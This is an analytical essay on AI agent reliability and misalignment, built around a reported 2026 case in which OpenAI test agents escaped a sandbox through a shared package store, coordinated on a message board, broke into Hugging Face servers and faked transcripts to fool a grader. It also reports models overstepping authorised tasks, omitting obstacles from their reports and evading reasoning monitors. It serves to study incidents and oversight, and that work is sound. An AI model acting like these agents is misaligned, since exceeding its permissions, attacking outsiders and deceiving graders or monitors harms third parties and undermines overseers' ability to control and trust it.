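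Other aspects of reliability did improve. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their average success rate, and they broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was still the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers trained their models to improve in these areas, but can't confirm it because the companies keep their training methods secret. If they are right, developers respond to some demands, and consistency is either harder to improve or a lower priority. More money would probably improve consistency sooner if it is a lower priority than if it is harder to improve.

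Developers can also sell unreliable agents to people who check the agents' work. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful to a programmer but unacceptable for handling an airline's refunds alone. Coding assistants have become very popular despite such failures, so a company can earn a lot without fixing them. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that firms will be slow to remove people from important work, but it is weaker evidence that the market will make it safe to remove them.

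Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the slow progress may not last. If reliability kept rising in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. They doubt it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They think agents need at least 99.9% accuracy, and perhaps 99.999%, before firms can ignore unpredictable failures in high-stakes work. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would fail ten times a day at 99.9% accuracy and once every ten days at 99.999%.

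The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one kind of agent software for each, and relies on another AI model to judge violations. It also doesn't measure misalignment. An agent that exceeded its authority in the same way every time would be perfectly consistent, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that a reliable agent can still pursue goals its user doesn't share. Misalignment might therefore remain even if the market solved reliability.

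### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The best recent case for commercial incentives is OpenAI's decision on 28 September to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users.

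Business customers would care about these faults. A firm can't delegate work to an agent that gives false reports, and it may have to pay for whatever the agent does without permission. OpenAI also gave up something valuable by shelving Astra. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Anthropic launched a competing model the same day, just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. A company that cared only about the next few weeks might have released Astra anyway.

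But customers were only one of the pressures on OpenAI. Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June and was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and the Hugging Face attack was still recent. The decision fits the market explanation, but fear of action by the courts or the Senate could also explain it. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each pressure mattered.

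Demand may even have contributed to the problem. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it is difficult to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its permissions. Customers notice unfinished tasks but may never learn that an agent used a service it wasn't supposed to touch, so developers who respond mainly to complaints will tend to make agents too persistent.

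OpenAI kept the underlying model and planned to find the cause of the faults, then reward the right behaviour in further training. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes better professional documents, coding and computer use at lower cost. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and that Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public.

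OpenAI had not fully solved the problem of honest reporting in its new model. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", and the blogger thezvi quotes the main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting" its work. GPT-6 Astra was the model OpenAI had already released, so GPT-6.2 could still be much better than the cancelled GPT-6.1. But the results show that OpenAI was willing to sell a model that was worse than its predecessor at something closely related to the reason for the cancellation. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the result, since a customer would have had trouble discovering it.

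### Faults that nobody complains about

If developers mostly fix what customers complain about, a growing share of the remaining faults will be ones customers don't notice. Suppose a model has 80 visible faults and 20 hidden ones, and its developer removes 90% of the visible faults and 10% of the hidden ones. Of the 26 that remain, 18 are hidden. The model is much better than before, but a good experience with it is now weaker evidence of what is still wrong.

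The objection is more serious if training sometimes hides a fault instead of removing it. If this happened to a tenth of the 72 visible faults the developer thought it had fixed, the model would have about 25 hidden faults, more than it started with. Customers would see a tenfold drop in the faults they knew about and would reward the developer for it, even if the hidden faults were the dangerous ones.

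Some evidence suggests that good behaviour and concealment can increase together, as may have happened when OpenAI trained o3 to avoid covert actions. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised tasks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that a model can score better on tests of this behaviour while its written reasoning becomes less useful for monitoring it. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests, according to findings quoted by thezvi.

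None of this shows that customer demand caused the concealment. The models also became more capable, which could have made them better at evading monitors regardless of what customers wanted. But customers pay for finished work and have little reason to pay for reasoning that a monitor can read. OpenAI warns in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

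Customers could uncover some hidden faults by checking an agent's account of its work. An airline could keep an independent log of every refund and compare it with the agent's report to find omissions. Such checks cost money, and small firms may not bother with them, but they would give developers a commercial reason to fix false reports. They wouldn't help with an agent that behaved well only when it knew about the log.

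Customers also can't demand better control of models they have never used. Based on tests it ran after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. If so, the company already had adequate safeguards but had not applied them to the agents it was testing internally. Commercial demand may help explain why the public products were safer, but it did much less to protect Hugging Face from agents that OpenAI wasn't selling.

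## What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 taught, and who learned from them

OpenAI's agents harmed other outsiders besides Hugging Face. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that by early October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and that it still considered the July attack the most severe case it had found. That attack also has the fullest public record, so it is the best case for checking how early people could have noticed the problem and what they did when they noticed it.

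### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can exploit a particular software weakness. OpenAI ran the benchmark without the filters that normally block such work and put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. But all the agents could reach one shared service, a store of software packages.

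In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traces the behaviour to the spring. On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through the package store, failed, and left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some had got onto the internet. Around that time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the store as a message board.

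On 26 June, agents took control of the store as administrators. An alert the next day led OpenAI's responders to the evaluation and its message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the store. Responders then discovered the takeover, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store without the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

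Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online. On 10 July, one agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed and shared them on a new message board. The next day, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Within 13 hours, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

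OpenAI let outside researchers study the agents' reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts and the main message board. (Cotra had debated early warnings with Narayanan the year before.) They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their task.

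Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have not been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Within hours, the agents found a way to generate the codes that counted as proof of success. But they expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and reject any code they had not obtained in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI had never added such a grader, so the agents could have submitted the codes and passed.

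Nobody has explained why the attack slowed when it did. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all 11 that the investigation identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended those runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI had not noticed the attack by then, so its safeguards deserve little credit for limiting the damage.

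Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about agents that had broken into OpenAI's internal systems prompted a new investigation, and on 20 July the two companies found they were looking at some of the same stolen credentials. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. The public learned who was responsible ten days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, but more than two months after the first note in the package store.

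### Two explanations of the same attack

Many of the mistakes would be familiar to any security team. OpenAI gave thousands of agents the same credentials, relied on a shared service to keep them apart, and restarted the evaluation soon after a serious compromise. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. On this reading, OpenAI needed better versions of precautions that other companies already take.

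OpenAI's later tests support this explanation. When it gave its models the instructions and software that customers use, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. These are the company's own results, and it ran the tests after it knew what to look for, but they suggest that fairly ordinary controls could have prevented most of the harm.

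A hundredfold reduction would have left about 7 of the 700 attackers. That is probably too few for mass collaboration, which depended on agents finding each other's work. But a single agent found the exposed credentials and then the first way into Hugging Face's servers, so a few persistent agents could still have done some damage.

The other explanation is that the agents behaved in a new way. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they divided up research, assigned each other jobs and developed rules for sharing equipment. Some ruined their own chances of passing in order to test ideas for the others. In at least 7% of the transcripts, an agent faked the record of a command, apparently to practise fooling the grader. Whenever Wijk and colleagues saw agents explain why they wanted to tamper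 with transcripts, the aim was to trick the grader, not people. But one agent also used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, which the investigators call deceptive.

Training had encouraged some of this. OpenAI found cases in which agents received a reward after copying a hidden answer or using off-limits parts of their environment. Such behaviour became more common during the training of the model that led the attack, an unreleased model built to be highly persistent. Better passwords would not remove this persistence, which OpenAI also described in a July post about another model. It said earlier models would stop when they hit a restriction and return to the user, whereas the new one often kept trying.

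None of this requires malice. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is reassuring about the agents' goals but not their methods, since they tried to get around a nonexistent check by attacking a company that had nothing to do with their test.

Both explanations seem correct. Security weaknesses explain how the agents could attack Hugging Face, and training helps explain why they tried. But the two explanations could lead to different fixes. A company that blames its network might close the gaps and keep training more persistent agents, while one that blames the training might decide to limit persistence, even though customers want agents that finish their work. Somebody else could conclude that evaluators should stop setting impossible tasks.

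The days after 5 July are the best evidence that security repairs alone are not enough. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found but still ran the same kinds of agents, and they found another way out within two days. The best evidence that people can control such agents is the effect of the customer-facing instructions. OpenAI's test environment also relied too heavily on one service for its isolation, so it fell short of the joint advice from Kapoor, Narayanan and the *AI 2027* forecasters to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

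OpenAI's August report describes the attack as an "outlier scenario" that needed several unlikely things to coincide. Its scale may have been an outlier, but the notices to more than 100 organisations suggest that agents overstepping their limits was much more common.

### Incidents that people learned about too late

The attack on Hugging Face can be compared with six other cases. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* covers the incidents at Google and Meta. Cybernews' *Wikimedia uncovers unauthorized activity by OpenAI's AI agents across its platforms* covers the one at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's breaches in July. The table lists the cases in roughly chronological order.

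| Case | Setting | When it happened | Who brought it to light, and when | Harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager who confided in ChatGPT | Product | April 2025 | His parents found the conversations and sued OpenAI in August 2025 | Death by suicide, for which OpenAI denies responsibility | Parental controls in September 2025 |
| Anthropic's models | Tests | From April 2026 | Anthropic, on 30 July | Breaches of three organisations; one model's malicious software ran on 15 systems | Halt to external cyber tests; riskier training paused for several weeks |
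| Wikimedia | Agents run by OpenAI | May 2026 | Wikimedia, in October | Unauthorised edits; contribution to a partial outage | Joint analysis with OpenAI |
| Australia's Medicare portal | Agents run by OpenAI | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI told the government on 10 September | Unauthorised access | OpenAI's disclosure principles, 16 September |
| Hugging Face | Test, after early signs in training | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July; OpenAI found its own role on 20 July | Theft of credentials, code and private data | Training pauses, outside investigation, new monitoring |
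| Meta's model | Test by an outside firm | By August 2026 | The Information reported it; Meta confirmed it in August | Changes to another company's internal systems | Meta blamed the firm's configuration |
| Google's model | Test | By October 2026 | Google acknowledged it by October | Unauthorised access to real systems | Google blamed the test's configuration |

The break-ins fit the normal-technology view in one important respect, because they were survivable and led companies to stop work, investigate and change their methods. If most of the roughly 100 cases that OpenAI has reported were much milder than the attack on Hugging Face, small failures also greatly outnumbered large ones, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

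OpenAI's agents disrupted Wikimedia in May and entered the Medicare portal in June, both before the attack on Hugging Face. These incidents were precursors, but they couldn't serve as warnings because nobody had recognised them by then. Wikimedia identified the agents' activity about five months after the disruption, and the Australian government waited 84 days to hear from OpenAI. If OpenAI had discovered the Medicare intrusion within a week, it would have had 16 days to act before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

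Most of the discoveries came from looking back. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of data for other unauthorised activity and expects the review to take months. The review is worthwhile, and one large failure can reveal many small ones that people had missed. But a society that finds the small failures only after the large one is not learning in the way the paperclip-robot example describes.

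Some people affected by an AI failure may never learn of it. *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, describes how agents took 53 images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT and posted them on outside websites. To protect privacy, OpenAI had removed the information linking the images to accounts, so it could not notify the people affected.

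Only one of the seven cases involved a product that customers were using. These are well-known incidents, not a random sample, so they can't show what share of serious harm comes from products. But a few clear cases are enough to show that serious harm can occur before a system reaches customers. If a test with real internet access counts as deployment, then deployment can begin by mistake, before anyone has decided that a system is ready.

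The product case also shows how a lesson can fail to spread. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which his parents allege encouraged him. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Users had exposed a related weakness in early 2023, when Bing's Sydney became erratic in long conversations. Sydney's failure didn't involve mishandling a crisis, but after it, testing whether a chatbot stays safe over hundreds of messages would have been an obvious precaution.

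### What incident databases can count

Sean McGregor modeled the AI Incident Database on aviation's safety records so that developers could look up earlier failures and avoid repeating them. The database relies on news reports, which seriously limits its coverage of failures inside AI companies. For example, nobody outside OpenAI could have added the message board to a public database in May.

METR has collected some of the missing cases. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones. METR particularly wants investigators to ask what "motives" led to an agent's behaviour and how training produced them. A useful public record would include these findings, because a developer who knew only that another company's agent had broken into a server wouldn't know what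 to change.

An incident database also needs to record how much companies use their agents. Suppose incidents double in a year while the number of agent runs grows tenfold. Each run has become 80% less likely to cause an incident, so companies could rightly claim progress, but victims could also rightly cite the doubled total as evidence of danger. Airlines publish how many flights they operate, but AI companies rarely publish comparable figures for internal agents.

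### Whether the pauses changed anything

OpenAI acted quickly once it knew that its agents were responsible. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model that led the attack. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had also paused parts of its other training for two weeks, and that its largest planned runs were still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. It says its stricter security measures have brought "great cost and delays" to its research, which suggests that the measures were substantive.

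On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, and this time used teams of agents to test whether they could escape from its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of how the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses they found and that its monitors would have detected any easy route to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October.

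OpenAI had become much faster at noticing an escape, which is evidence that it had learned. In July, agents were on the internet for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to investigate, whereas in September it began the pause on the day of the incident. But the September model still got out, after the company had spent two months strengthening its security. OpenAI seems to have improved more at catching agents than at containing them, and catching them helps only if they can't do much harm before they are caught.

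Outsiders also can't tell whether the second pause lasted long enough. OpenAI had promised to resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so it was judging its own work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found several new vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this.

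Attackers can learn from these incidents too. OpenAI expects criminals to use groups of agents deliberately, and warns that their attacks will be more sophisticated than this one. This risk is a good reason to tell software makers about a weakness before publishing it, as OpenAI did with the maker of the package store, but a much weaker reason to delay telling a victim.

### What governments did

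An official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency is conducting an industry-wide investigation of AI companies. The investigation may not be a response to the attack, since Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed what happened at Hugging Face. It could lead to a lawsuit, a settlement or nothing, so it doesn't yet show that regulators have corrected anything.

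The White House's main public response was a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. NDTV Profit reported that it has no legal force. Outside auditing is a sensible idea, because an auditor who had seen the June alert could have asked why the evaluation was still running. But a voluntary accord can't force a company to show an auditor its alerts or to stop a run when the auditor objects. Gizmodo reported that Trump appointed Jay Clayton on 4 October to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Whether that makes the accord more effective will depend on the powers and staff he gets.

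Reporting laws are more likely to produce information that companies would prefer to keep private. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Act's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives developers five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. These duties already apply, although the EU has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk uses until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

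California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But most of the Act's definition of such an incident depends on death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to evade control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The agents at Hugging Face injured nobody and were mainly trying to deceive an automated grader, so a company could plausibly argue that it did not have to report the incident.

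New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. A short deadline would help victims when a company discovers an incident and keeps quiet. It would have done little to speed up public disclosure of the July attack, because OpenAI went public the day after it linked its agents to the attack. These deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so they don't require it to discover one quickly, and much of the delay in 2026 came before anyone had made the link.

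Companies could also have procedures that fail in practice. When OpenAI's agents began leaving each other notes in May 2026, the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* already had sections on detecting critical safety incidents and reporting them externally. The on-call staff who let the evaluation continue in June had found the right facts but needed clearer instructions about which facts should stop a run. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

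### How aviation investigates failures

Aviation had a similar problem in 1974. The crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same terrain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

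NASA began a confidential reporting system in 1976 so that pilots and controllers could describe mistakes before they caused deaths. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, which gives pilots a reason to report mistakes nobody else noticed. Engineers at an AI company have less reason to report such mistakes if they expect a report to delay a release or embarrass their employer.

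Accident investigators are also independent. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence from an airline or manufacturer, and it publishes what it thinks caused the accident. It can't write regulations or punish anyone. Companies take part because they know their equipment best, but they don't decide what the investigators may ask.

Wijk and colleagues had much less freedom. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI's handling of the incident and its plans to fix the problem were outside their scope, so they couldn't investigate why staff had allowed the evaluation to continue in June, which is perhaps the most useful question for other companies. They also say their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their judgement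 calls, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back twice and giving them more data when they found gaps.

Better legal powers would not solve every problem. Wijk and colleagues couldn't question the model that led the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it as a precaution. Aviation investigators, by contrast, can usually test another aircraft of the same type without endangering anyone. Some of these agents had also learned to falsify parts of their transcripts, a problem flight recorders don't have. The investigators needed AI to read the enormous record, and the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

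These obstacles make it more important to start investigating early, while an incident is small enough for people to understand. International aviation rules provide for investigations of serious near misses as well as crashes. A similar rule for AI could have covered the package store takeover that OpenAI discovered on 5 July. An outside investigation would have taken longer than the two days before testing resumed, but investigators might have started by asking why hundreds of supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages.
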